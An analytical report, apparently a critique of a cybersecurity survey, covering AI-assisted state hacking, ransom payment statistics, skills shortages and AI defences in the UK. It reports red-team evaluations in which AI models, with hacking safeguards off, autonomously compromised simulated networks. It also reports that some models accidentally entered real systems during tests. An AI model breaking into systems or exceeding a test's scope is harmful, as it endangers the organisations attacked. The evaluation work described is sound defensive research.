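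Google's findings for the same period are more modest. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, when Censuswide ran the survey, and describes "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people) and malware development. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026) adds that government-backed groups used AI to write code, gather information about targets, research publicly known flaws and support their work after a break-in. These uses span nearly every stage of an attack, but AI helped with separate tasks. By this account, AI was making state hackers more efficient in late 2025 but had not yet replaced many of them.

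In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had moved since February from early experiments with generative models to "industrial-scale" use. Its evidence came from Gemini (Google's AI model), its researchers and the incidents that its Mandiant unit investigates. The Mandiant cases come from victims' networks, so they can include attackers who never used a Google model. Anthropic published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 numbered groups under it, compared with one for the report on the Chinese campaign. However, some of the 37 are probably criminals, and a company will also find more groups if it looks harder.

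The published cases are a minimum, because these reports miss what attackers do with models that no company monitors. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, and the NCSC has found that attackers often do.

The groups that companies have named so far offer little support for the idea that AI turns smaller nations into near-peers. They come overwhelmingly from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which already had capable hackers. This may partly be because investigators concentrate on those four countries. Freely available tools could still help smaller nations catch up. In autumn 2026 the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using one such tool, Artex, which directs AI agents to attack a network. Someone reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October.

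### What the models could do by the end of 2026

AI models became much better at hacking after Censuswide finished the survey. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of how well it could break into systems. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that a model that finds flaws efficiently is useful to software developers, but that attackers can also exploit the same flaws faster and on a larger scale than before.

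Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested Mythos, using simulated company networks, so the evidence doesn't rest solely on Anthropic's claims, which could have been marketing. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and no publicly released model had completed it before April 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed the attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

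AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the NCSC. It follows many of the practices that experts recommend, and the designers didn't plant a flaw for the models to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, which AISI tested with their safeguards against hacking switched off:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median cost of a success |
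|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth broke off for technical reasons) | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

All three models came out between July and November 2026, so models went from complete failure to complete success in a few months at most. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A real attack would be harder. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have been caught. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. All twelve successes were on the same network, so they are weaker evidence about other networks than successes on twelve different ones would be.

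The NCSC accepted these limits. In a blog post of 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026), it still urged all organisations to reconsider their risks. The agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, mainly those with weak basic security. It expects open models to catch up during 2027. It also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, and Armis collected its survey answers in 2025.

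Counts of software flaws are another way to look for the effect of AI, but they are easy to misread. Suppose researchers recorded 50,000 flaws one year and, with AI's help, 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited 1% of each year's flaws.

Attackers would still have gained even though the share stayed at 1%, because they would have exploited 1,000 flaws instead of 500, and defenders would have had to pick those out from twice as many harmless ones. The figure also counts flaws, not attacks, so a flaw that one hacker used once counts as much as one that thousands of criminals used for months. Nor does it show whether the attackers had help from AI.

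### The NCSC's forecast for 2028

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC predicted that attackers are "highly likely" (roughly 80–90% probability) to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC's announcement of the forecast, describes the UK in its headline as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". Constantin reports that the agency also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028.

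These are two separate predictions. Ransomware is mainly a criminal tool, and a single attack on a water company, for example, would fulfil the first prediction. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, combines the two and tells readers to expect repeated AI-powered attacks on infrastructure, probably from hostile states. That is stronger than the NCSC's claim about ransomware, and the change resembles what happened to the 54% figure.

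The agency's main reason is the poor state of British technology. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes Horne as saying that organisations have been "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. AI lets attackers find the resulting weaknesses on a scale that used to be impossible. Horne also pointed out how many physical processes depend on computers, from electricity switching to sluice gates. According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), he took hackers' October attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets as a sign of how easy such targets are. Woollacott adds that infrastructure operators' own use of AI gives attackers more to attack.

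The NCSC's argument about states also rests on motive. Drawing on secret intelligence, the NCSC judges that China highly likely intends to use AI against British infrastructure and is better placed to do so than any other state.

The NCSC's forecast of how attackers will use AI is more modest than Armis's foreword. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the agency expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and expand existing techniques, not to hand whole attacks to autonomous systems. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want. Both judgements predate the Zero Energy results, in which the models carried out a whole attack alone, so the agency may revise its view on autonomous attacks.

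An earlier forecast helps in judging this one. In an assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective, leading to more frequent and more intense attacks. For a long time the increase was hard to see. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Yet in September Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

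Two months later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors. Some of the rise may be because the agency has become better at recognising these attacks, since the tools are conspicuous and it now knows them by name. This is still the first clear official statement that the increase has begun. It came almost a year after Armis's respondents answered the survey, and it covers attackers in general, without estimating how many work for states.

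### Old weaknesses and cheaper attacks

Sceptics can point out that AI has changed little about how attackers get in. Most successful attacks in the NCSC's latest year still relied on familiar methods. According to Martin, the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" even in the attacks by AI agents that it has seen since September. It thinks ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of these attacks. On this view, a company worried about AI-led cyberwarfare should take the same precautions it needed before, by installing updates and securing its logins.

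The AI models behave much as the sceptics would expect. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into real systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most cases they used basic means such as exposed passwords.

One exception came in October 2026, when researchers using AI found two critical, previously unknown flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites depend on. The flaws could in theory have let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Governments and companies rushed to update, and Edinburgh's city council took its website offline, O'Sullivan reports. AI can evidently find important flaws that people have missed, but so far the NCSC expects this to matter less than old flaws.

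AI can still make a difference when attackers use old weaknesses, because it can make more of those weaknesses worth exploiting. Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer has a 5% chance of earning a criminal £10,000, so it is worth £500 on average. If the attempt takes a skilled hacker several days and costs £2,000, nobody will bother. If an AI agent can make the attempt for £150, it becomes profitable, and so do attacks on thousands of similar companies. (The numbers are invented, though £150 is not far from the median cost of a success on Zero Energy.) These attacks would all count as familiar methods in the NCSC's statistics, and the share of familiar methods would stay the same while the number of victims grew.

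David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gives another reason why attackers may benefit from AI first. An attack either works or fails, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no such signal, and they work on live systems, where an automated mistake can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent.

Similar reasoning applies to states. A government doesn't need an attack to make money, but it has a limited number of skilled hackers and has to choose their targets. Cheap AI agents would let it attack suppliers and mid-sized firms that it used to ignore.

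How much a state gains from AI also depends on its aim. AI agents currently generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect. This is a serious drawback for espionage, the most common reason for a state to break into a British company, because spies need to stay hidden, often for months. It matters less to criminals who reveal themselves with a ransom note, or to saboteurs who need only a few hours. The NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

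## The average ransom payment of £7.7 million

Among UK respondents to the Armis survey, Williams reports, the average ransom payment rose from £5.6 million in the 2025 edition to £7.71 million in 2026. About 44% said their average payout exceeds their organisation's annual cybersecurity budget. Ransom payments are the easiest part of the survey to check independently, because victims pay nearly all ransoms in Bitcoin, whose transactions are public, and American banks report suspicious payments to the US Treasury.

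In its press release, Armis gives the "average global ransomware payout in 2025" as $11.61 million, £7.71 million and €8.44 million. In the 2026 edition, the dollar figure is the average for the United States and the pound figure is the average for the UK. They are different sums, as Infosecurity Magazine converts the British figure to $10.3 million. The euro figure is probably the average for France, Italy and Germany, whose individual averages are €8.29 million, €8.29 million and €8.7 million. The release leaves out Australia, which had the highest average.

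### How a few answers set the average

The 2025 edition contains the full range of answers, but the 2026 edition doesn't. Armis asked, "When making a ransomware payout, how much does your company pay on average?", and respondents chose a band. The limits in the British version look odd because they are round dollar amounts converted at 79p to the dollar.

| Average payment, UK version | US version | UK respondents | US respondents |
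|---|---|---|---|
| Under £395,000 | Under $500,000 | 1% | 1% |
| £395,000 to £790,000 | $500,000 to $1m | 7% | 11% |
| £790,000 to £1.58m | $1m to $2m | 10% | 11% |
| £1.58m to £3.95m | $2m to $5m | 8% | 9% |
| £3.95m to £7.9m | $5m to $10m | 12% | 10% |
| £7.9m to £23.7m | $10m to $30m | 6% | 10% |
| £23.7m to £39.5m | $30m to $50m | 5% | 8% |
| Over £39.5m | Over $50m | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Any payment** | | **49%** | **60%** |

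About 246 of the 501 British respondents therefore said their company had paid a ransom. The question has no time limit, so the payments could date from any year.

Armis doesn't explain how it calculated an average from payment bands. A common method is to assume everyone in a band paid the midpoint. For France, Germany and Italy this gives about €8.6 million, close to the €8.5 million Armis printed. For the UK it gives £7.5 million, but Armis printed £5.6 million. Rounding in the chart is too small to explain the gap. Armis may have calculated the British figure differently.

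If £7.5 million is right, the British average rose by less than 3% in the 2026 edition, not 38%. The average in the other European figures also changed little. It fell slightly from €8.5 million to €8.44 million, although Armis writes that payouts continue to climb "across regions".

A few large answers can greatly change this average. If each answer is counted as the middle of its band, the 26 or so British respondents above £23.7 million account for nearly half of the total. If ten people moved from the £395,000 to £790,000 band to the £23.7 million to £39.5 million band, the average would rise by about £1.3 million. The median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, would be the same whether those 26 companies had paid £24 million or £240 million each. On the 2025 chart, the British median lies between £1.58 million and £3.95 million.

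The American answers are also strangely even. Each of the six bands from $500,000 to $50 million drew between 8% and 11% of respondents, which would make ransoms of $30 million to $50 million nearly as common as ransoms below $1 million. People who don't know the amount and pick a band at random would produce this pattern. Because the bands get much wider towards the top, random picks among those six would average about $12 million, close to the American average in the 2026 edition. The British answers are less even, but guesses would push the British average up in the same way.

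The lowest and highest bands required respondents to type in an amount, which may have discouraged some people from choosing them. Only 1% of American respondents chose the lowest band. Yet the ransom was $250,000 or less in about 60% of the incidents reported to the US Treasury between 2022 and 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value of* (2026).

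The figures for single industries are even less reliable. In the 2025 edition, financial companies in the EU and utilities in the United States and Australia have the same average, €10,156,617, so at least one is presumably a copying error. Among companies in oil, gas, mining, construction and agriculture, the share paying $10 million to $30 million rose from 16% to 41% in a year.

Armis wrote that 12% of British companies paid between £3.95 million and £7.9 million. SecurityBrief UK misreported this as one in eight paying over £7.9 million for a single attack. The share is nearly right by coincidence, since the three bands above £7.9 million add up to 11%.

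### Comparing the answers with traced payments

If 49% of 1,000 large British organisations had each paid £5.6 million once, they would have paid about £2.7 billion, or $3.7 billion. Britain probably has more than 1,000 organisations of this size. With 2,500, the total would be £6.9 billion. The 246 respondents' companies alone would have paid £1.4 billion, provided no two respondents work for the same one.

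| Source | Total | Period | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armis's average, 1,000 organisations assumed | $3.7bn | Any time | Large UK organisations |
| Armis's average, respondents only | $1.8bn | Any time | About 246 UK organisations |
| US Treasury | $4.5bn | 2013 to 2024 | Victims named in US filings |
| Blockchain tracing | $0.8bn | 2025 | Victims worldwide |

Armis itself cites the $4.5 billion as a total for "the past decade". It links to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Surpassed $4.5 Billion*, which correctly gives the period as 2013 to 2024, or twelve years. The figure originally comes from *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN. The total consists of $2.4 billion up to 2021 and $2.1 billion from 2022 to 2024.

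The $4.5 billion in ransom payments that FinCEN recorded over twelve years would cover only about 390 payments at the American average in Armis's 2026 edition. FinCEN counted 4,194 incidents in the last three of those years, with an average of about $500,000 each, and the median payment in 2024 was $155,257. FinCEN's figures would be expected to be lower because its data includes small firms, but its entire total for 2024, $734 million, would cover only 24 ransoms of $30 million.

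FinCEN's data covers only what financial institutions in the American system noticed and reported, so most British payments are probably absent. It also includes some attempted payments, which makes the total too high. For the years up to 2021, FinCEN gives $2.4 billion in the summary but $1.56 billion in the section on method. With the lower amount, the twelve-year total is about $3.7 billion.

Blockchain tracing is a better comparison because it covers the whole world. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, identifies digital wallets belonging to ransomware gangs and adds up what they receive. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's 2025 total as about $820 million. Chainalysis misses payments to wallets it hasn't yet linked to a gang, so its totals tend to rise later. Its 2024 total rose from $813 million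 to $892 million, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million.

Armis's question set no time limit, so the payments may have been made over several years, which makes the comparison less stark. Spread evenly over five years, $3.7 billion is about $730 million a year. That is still more than 80% of the worldwide total for 2024, and it would come from only 1,000 British organisations. If Britain accounted for a tenth of the world's ransom payments, which seems high, the worldwide total would have to be over $7 billion a year, about eight times what Chainalysis found. Victims often keep payments secret, but the transfers are still recorded on the blockchain. Tracing could well miss a lot of money, but it is hard to see how it could miss this much.

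Armis's other results also suggest that too many respondents reported a payment. In the 2025 edition, 67% of respondents worldwide said their company had ever been breached, while between 49% and 60% in each region said it had paid a ransom. If those answers were accurate, roughly four in five breached companies would have paid.

The budget question has a similar problem, because some people probably agreed that their average ransom payout exceeds their annual security budget even though their organisation had never paid a ransom. In the 2026 edition, 61% of American respondents agreed, but 30% said their organisation had not had to pay, so at most 70% had paid. If both figures are shares of all American respondents, and everyone who agreed had paid, then at least 87% of the organisations that paid spend less on security in a year than on an average ransom. Armis gives no British share for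 payment in 2026, so the UK's 44% can't be checked in the same way.

### What ransomware victims told Sophos

Sophos, a British security company that sells ransomware protection, surveys only organisations hit by ransomware in the past year. Its *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) covers 120 of them, each with 100 to 5,000 employees. Sophos removed ransoms of $40 million or more so that a few extreme answers would not distort the results.

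Its findings give some support to the idea that British companies face very large demands. The median demand in the UK was $2.5 million, the highest of any country, and 65% of demands were for at least $1 million. An IT manager who gave Armis a figure in the millions may have been remembering a real demand. But criminals often accept less than they first ask for, and many victims don't pay.

Sophos gives no average payment for the UK. Only 18% of the British organisations, at most 22, had paid and got their data back, which is too few for a reliable average.

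Armis and Sophos disagree about the direction of change. Sophos found that the median British demand had fallen by 53% in a year, that the share of victims who paid and recovered their data had dropped from 54%, and that more were restoring their files from backups. The two surveys cover different sizes of company, and results from a sample of 120 can vary a lot from year to year. But Chainalysis also found that victims were paying less often, with a record low of 28% worldwide in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the median payment nevertheless rose steeply, to nearly $60,000. A rise in the typical payment is therefore plausible, though from a tiny fraction of Armis's figure.

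Estimates of how often British victims pay vary widely. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint puts the share at 58%. Even at that rate, for 49% of large British organisations to have paid, criminals would have had to extort about 84% of them once each. At the 28% rate, they would have had to extort each organisation about twice on average.

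Armis Labs also claims that lost business and data recovery often cost three times the ransom demand. In Sophos's survey, British victims spent an average of $1.49 million on recovery, less than the median demand. Sophos's *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a typical worldwide recovery cost of $1.7 million.

### Ransoms as a cost of cyberwarfare

Armis presents these averages as a cost of cyberwarfare, but its question didn't cover who received the money. The 2025 edition's list of threats has ransomware and state-sponsored attacks as separate options. Most ransomware groups that target the UK want money and are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), and Russia merely tolerates many of them.

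Some ransomware counts as cyberwarfare. A state may direct a gang, as Russian intelligence did with Evil Corp, or keep the proceeds, as North Korea does. Average payments reported in a survey don't distinguish these cases from ordinary extortion. They also leave out attacks in which nobody pays, as seems to have happened at Jaguar Land Rover.

On 3 December 2026 the British government confirmed that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical national infrastructure. The ban is not yet law, but ministers plan to include it in the National Security Bill.

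It is doubtful that banning ransom payments by selected organisations would deter attackers. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, notes that the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers, so criminals may not know that a victim is forbidden to pay. Many of them attack whoever is vulnerable anyway.

Other companies could still pay, as long as the payment doesn't breach sanctions. The government has dropped an earlier plan to make victims tell officials before paying. Medium and large organisations would instead have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it, send a further report after 28 days, and disclose any payment after making it. These reports would give officials a much better basis than a survey for estimating what large British companies pay. The government currently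 relies largely on voluntary reports, and just over 300 businesses reported a ransomware attack through its Report Fraud service in the past year.

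## The shortage of expertise and money for AI defences

Among the 500 UK respondents to the 2026 edition, 45% said their organisation lacks the expertise to implement and manage AI-powered security tools, and 46% said it lacks the budget and resources to invest in them, Williams reports. A year earlier, SecurityBrief UK put those shares at 48% and half. Worldwide, both shares rose:

| Share who say their organisation lacks | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
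|---|---|---|
| The expertise, UK | 48% | 45% |
| The expertise, worldwide | 50% | 55% |
| The budget, UK | 50% | 46% |
| The budget, worldwide | 49% | 54% |

The British falls are within sampling error, which would be about ±6 points for a comparison of the two UK samples even if Censuswide had drawn them at random. The worldwide rises are bigger than their margin of about ±3 points, and they understate the change elsewhere because they include Britain. Across the other five countries combined, the share lacking expertise rose from about 51% to 59%, and the share lacking money from about 49% to 57%.

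Armis doesn't explain why Britain differs, and interprets the worldwide rise as companies' ambitions exceeding their abilities. It found that 78% of respondents worldwide said they had put more money into AI-enhanced security tools than in earlier years. But companies often discover what they can't do only when they start installing something, so the rising share reporting a lack of expertise could also be a sign that more companies are adopting these tools. The technology industry fits this reading, as Armis found that 86% had increased their spending on such tools and 58% lacked the expertise to run them. If the answers reflected only a shortage of technical staff, the share in technology companies should be well below the worldwide 55%.

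### Confidence in detection and unsecured systems

Despite these shortages, 81% of UK respondents are confident that their organisation can detect and respond to a coordinated attack. But 39% said their organisation had suffered an attack and had still not secured itself adequately. At least 20% of the sample, or about half of that 39%, must have given both answers.

Armis's explanation is that companies mistake compliance for resilience, feeling ready because they passed an audit that never tested whether they could stop an attack. Armis adds that security leaders may underestimate simple tasks such as patching (installing fixes for known flaws) and overestimate their ability at complex ones. This is plausible, but Armis offers no survey result that tests it.

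Other explanations are less troubling. A company can be good at noticing intruders and still have old equipment it hasn't replaced. "Adequately" also depends on the manager's standards, and a manager who knows the network well may be the hardest to satisfy. The item is also double-barrelled, since it combines a past attack with a present weakness.

Like Armis's survey, the government study *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) found high confidence among businesses. Ipsos and Perspective Economics interviewed 1,061 businesses for it by telephone in 2024. In just 9% of large businesses, the person responsible for security both lacked confidence in handling a breach and had nobody outside the business to do it. Yet an official survey also published in 2025 found that 73% of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, so roughly a quarter had none.

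Answers to Armis's question on response times give more reason to doubt such self-assessments. In the 2025 edition, 58% of respondents worldwide said their organisation typically responds to a significant attack during or after it. A year later, 43% said this, and 53% said they typically detect such an attack hours, days or even months before it occurs. Attackers often scan a network before breaking in, so early detection is possible. But it is hard to believe that most large organisations usually manage it, particularly when half of the same respondents said they hadn't secured their systems after an earlier attack.

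### What AI defences do

AI defences are security tools that use machine learning or language models for work that analysts would otherwise do by hand or leave undone. Most of that work is spotting unusual behaviour, sorting alerts, responding to attacks, and finding and fixing flaws. In the 2025 edition, Armis found that 94% of respondents wanted at least one AI tool, most often one that detects anomalies (43%).

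Armis itself gives little evidence that the tools work. In the 2025 edition, it writes that AI is "already proving its worth" and gives one example, the US Treasury, which credited AI with recovering $1 billion in improper payments. That has little to do with keeping foreign hackers out of a network.

A tool that spots unusual behaviour records what is normal for each user and device, such as login times, locations and the amount of data sent, and flags departures from it. This could catch a spy who logs in with a stolen password but behaves differently from the real user. To run such a tool, a company has to collect logs from most of its systems, give the tool time to learn, and adjust it whenever the business changes, because a merger or a new office can look like an attack.

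False alarms are the main difficulty, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, of which ten belong to an attack. A tool that catches 90% of the malicious events and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would still leave about 100 false alerts. A vendor's claim of "90% detection" therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and the number of events.

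Independent tests of detection exist but are limited. MITRE, an American non-profit, copies the methods of known hacking groups in a laboratory and records what each product detects. This allows a fair comparison of products against the same attack, but a laboratory is more orderly than a real company, and the test can't measure how many breaches a product prevents. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, three of the biggest vendors, did not take part in the 2025 round.

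A language model can help sort alerts by reading each one, gathering the related records, summarising what happened and suggesting how urgent it is. This has an obvious use, since 19% of respondents worldwide in the 2026 edition said the volume of alerts overwhelms their team.

The best evidence comes from randomised trials run by Microsoft, which sells the assistant they tested, Security Copilot. Experienced security staff who used it were 22% faster and 7% more accurate than those who did the same set tasks without it. If real work went the same way, a team could handle about 28% more cases in the same time. In a separate trial, the assistant made people new to the field 26% faster and 44% more accurate. The larger gain for beginners matters for the 45% figure because it suggests that a good tool can replace some of the expertise a company lacks. But the trials date from 2023 and early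 2024, used prepared exercises, and don't show whether beginners would notice when the assistant was wrong about a real attack.

**Automated response** tools act by themselves, for example by cutting a laptop off from the network or locking an account. They respond quickly, which helps most at night and at weekends. But a mistake can do serious harm, since the tool might lock out a hospital's doctors or stop a production line. Someone has to decide in advance which actions the tool may take alone, and to do that they need to know which systems the business can't do without.

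Supporters of automation often cite IBM's 2025 survey of 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Those that used AI and automation extensively in security contained a breach 80 days sooner than those that used none, and the breach cost them $1.9 million less. This correlation may not be due to the tools, because organisations with more money and better staff are more likely to buy them and would probably contain a breach faster anyway. IBM also sells security products. A trial that switched automated response on at randomly chosen sites and left it off at others would be far more informative.

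Giving software so much control is a well-documented risk. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. No AI was involved, but an automated defence that made the same bad decision on thousands of machines could do similar damage.

The evidence for AI defences is strongest for finding and fixing software flaws, because testers can check whether a flaw exists and whether a fix works. In the August 2025 final of a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven fully automated systems searched widely used open-source software for planted flaws. Together they found 54 and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. AI models have become much better at this since then.

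### Project Glasswing and the queue for fixes

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable model.

Fixing the flaws has proved harder than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws in that count. If the 217 fixes took the seven months since April, clearing the rest at the same pace would take about 13 years.

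The outlook is better than that. Some of the reports were probably only weeks old, the ledger may be out of date, and maintainers can use AI to write fixes, as DARPA's contest showed. But someone still has to confirm each flaw, check that the fix breaks nothing else and release it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and an AI model can produce reports far faster than they can read them.

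A released fix also protects nobody until users install it. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to act now because a wave of patches is coming to address decades of neglected maintenance. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix repaired, and AI makes this faster, so a company that installs patches slowly may be worse off after the release than before. In Armis's survey, only 39% of respondents worldwide said they deal with increasingly sophisticated attacks by fixing weaknesses beforehand. Respondents could select several answers, and fewer chose this one than strong passwords.

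AI that finds software flaws creates a lot of ordinary work for British companies. Someone has to know which machines run the affected software, test the update and schedule the downtime. An AI tool can help list the updates a firm needs, but they will pile up if the firm doesn't have the staff to install them.

### Official figures on skills and spending

The official skills survey is the best check on the 45%, since it covers "deploying autonomous cyber defences". It found a skills gap in this task at 15% of large businesses (250 or more employees), 14% of all businesses and 5% of public sector organisations. The Armis edition closest in time to the survey, from 2025, gave a UK figure of 48%, more than three times the figure for large businesses.

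Part of the difference comes from definitions. The official researchers counted a gap only if the person in charge wasn't confident about the task, considered it at least somewhat important and hadn't outsourced it. A company that pays a specialist firm to run its AI tools therefore has no gap by this definition, even if it lacks the expertise itself, and 49% of large businesses outsource some of their security. The official figure for large businesses is also imprecise, with a margin of error of around ±10 points, because only about 50 of them answered the question. If half of the 48% in Armis's survey had outsourced the work, the remaining 24% would be just within the official figure's margin of error.

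The two surveys therefore differ less than they appear to. Perhaps half of large organisations don't have staff who can run AI defences, but a much smaller share have no outside help either. But 23% of the businesses that outsource told Ipsos they weren't confident they could judge whether a provider was good value.

Basic skills look much better in large companies:

| Skills gap | All businesses | Large businesses |
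|---|---|---|
| At least one basic task, such as setting up a firewall | 49% | 13% |
| At least one advanced task, such as analysing a breach | 30% | 25% |
| Deploying autonomous defences (one of the advanced tasks) | 14% | 15% |

There is little sign of a general shortage of security workers. The study estimated that about 143,000 people work in such jobs and that the yearly shortfall is 3,800, down from 11,100 two reports earlier. Advertisements for core security jobs fell by 33% in 2024. Only 17% of them were open to people with less than a year's experience, compared with 25% in 2022.

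In 53% of British cybersecurity companies, staff used AI in their daily work, but only 42% of the companies had trained anyone in it. Of those that had tried to recruit, 15% had hired somebody with AI skills. Recruiters complained that candidates listed AI skills on their CVs without much experience, and one manager had seen advertisements asking for three years' work with generative AI, which hardly anyone could have had. Some employers feared that AI would take over the junior jobs in which people learn the trade. If it does, it could lead to a shortage of experienced staff later, even though it eases the current one.

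All of this dates from 2024, before models could break into a defended network, so the need for such skills has probably grown since. PwC (2025) asked 3,887 executives in 72 countries what had held back their use of AI for cyber defence, and the two most common answers were a lack of knowledge about applying it (50%) and a lack of relevant skills (41%). PwC sells advice on both, but its results are close to Armis's.

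The shortage of money is harder to check, because the government's figures cover the security industry and not its customers' budgets. According to *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), the industry's revenue in the UK rose by 11% to £14.7 billion. That includes exports and sales to government, so it gives only a rough idea of whether companies are spending more. In PwC's *AI and cybersecurity investment surge to the top of UK boardroom agendas* (2025), 85% of UK businesses expected their cyber budget to grow in 2026, so British security budgets don't seem to be shrinking. This doesn't contradict the 46% in Armis's survey who lack the money for AI tools, because a budget can grow and still be too small. But nearly any department would say it could use more money.

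### AI tools or basic practice

Armis and the NCSC both think British organisations are badly prepared, but they recommend different things. In the 2026 edition, Armis writes that "combating AI-driven threats requires AI-driven defenses". A year earlier it had called AI-powered defence the only way to counter such threats. Armis sells these defences, but its argument should still be judged on its merits. If an AI agent can get through a network in seconds, no human team can respond in time, so the defence must also be automatic.

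That depends on how fast attacks are. Outsiders can't check Armis's figure of seconds, and the fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. A team that was watching would have had time to react. But an attack that starts at seven in the evening would be over soon after midnight, and many companies have nobody on duty during those hours. Automated response makes most sense then. It may not need AI, since a simple rule can also disconnect a machine.

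Armis's respondents don't all seem to share its view. Worldwide, 82% said they had taken measures to detect and counter AI-powered attacks, but only 49% said they had deployed AI-powered security tools. At least a third therefore believe that they are countering AI without AI. (They may be wrong, or they may have answered the two questions carelessly.)

The NCSC blames old weaknesses. Horne expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Woollacott). In *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (O'Flaherty, 2026), he blames "years of technical debt" (upgrades and repairs that organisations put off) and a failure to take even basic precautions.

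He wants large firms to replace old technology and to have a renewal plan "by Monday lunch" (Ingham, 2026, *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology*). The case for replacing it has become stronger as AI has improved. When a manufacturer stops supporting a product, it usually stops issuing fixes, so any new flaw that an AI model finds is never fixed and helps only attackers. About 21% of Armis's respondents worldwide named old or unsupported technology as a security gap.

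This also helps explain why large companies can report few gaps in basic skills and still fail at basic security. Only 3% of them lacked confidence in setting up automatic updates. Doing that on one laptop is easy, but a hospital scanner or a factory controller may be too old to update or too important to switch off.

The government promotes basic security practice mainly through Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that dates from 2014. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. At the standard level, organisations assess themselves and a certification body reviews their answers. The higher level, Plus, adds an independent technical audit, as NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains. Between April 2024 and March 2025 the scheme issued 37,298 standard certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates.

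In its annual review for 2024, NCSC (2024) states that businesses with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, which is the figure officials quote most often for the scheme's benefit. That would be an enormous effect, but the review gives no study design. Certified companies are probably more careful in other ways, so they would make fewer claims even without the certificate. Many small firms also receive basic insurance automatically with the certificate, and a firm that never chose its policy may be less likely to claim than one that bought cover because it felt at risk. The scheme's controls block common methods of attack, so they very likely have some benefit, but it is unknown how much of the 92% reduction they cause.

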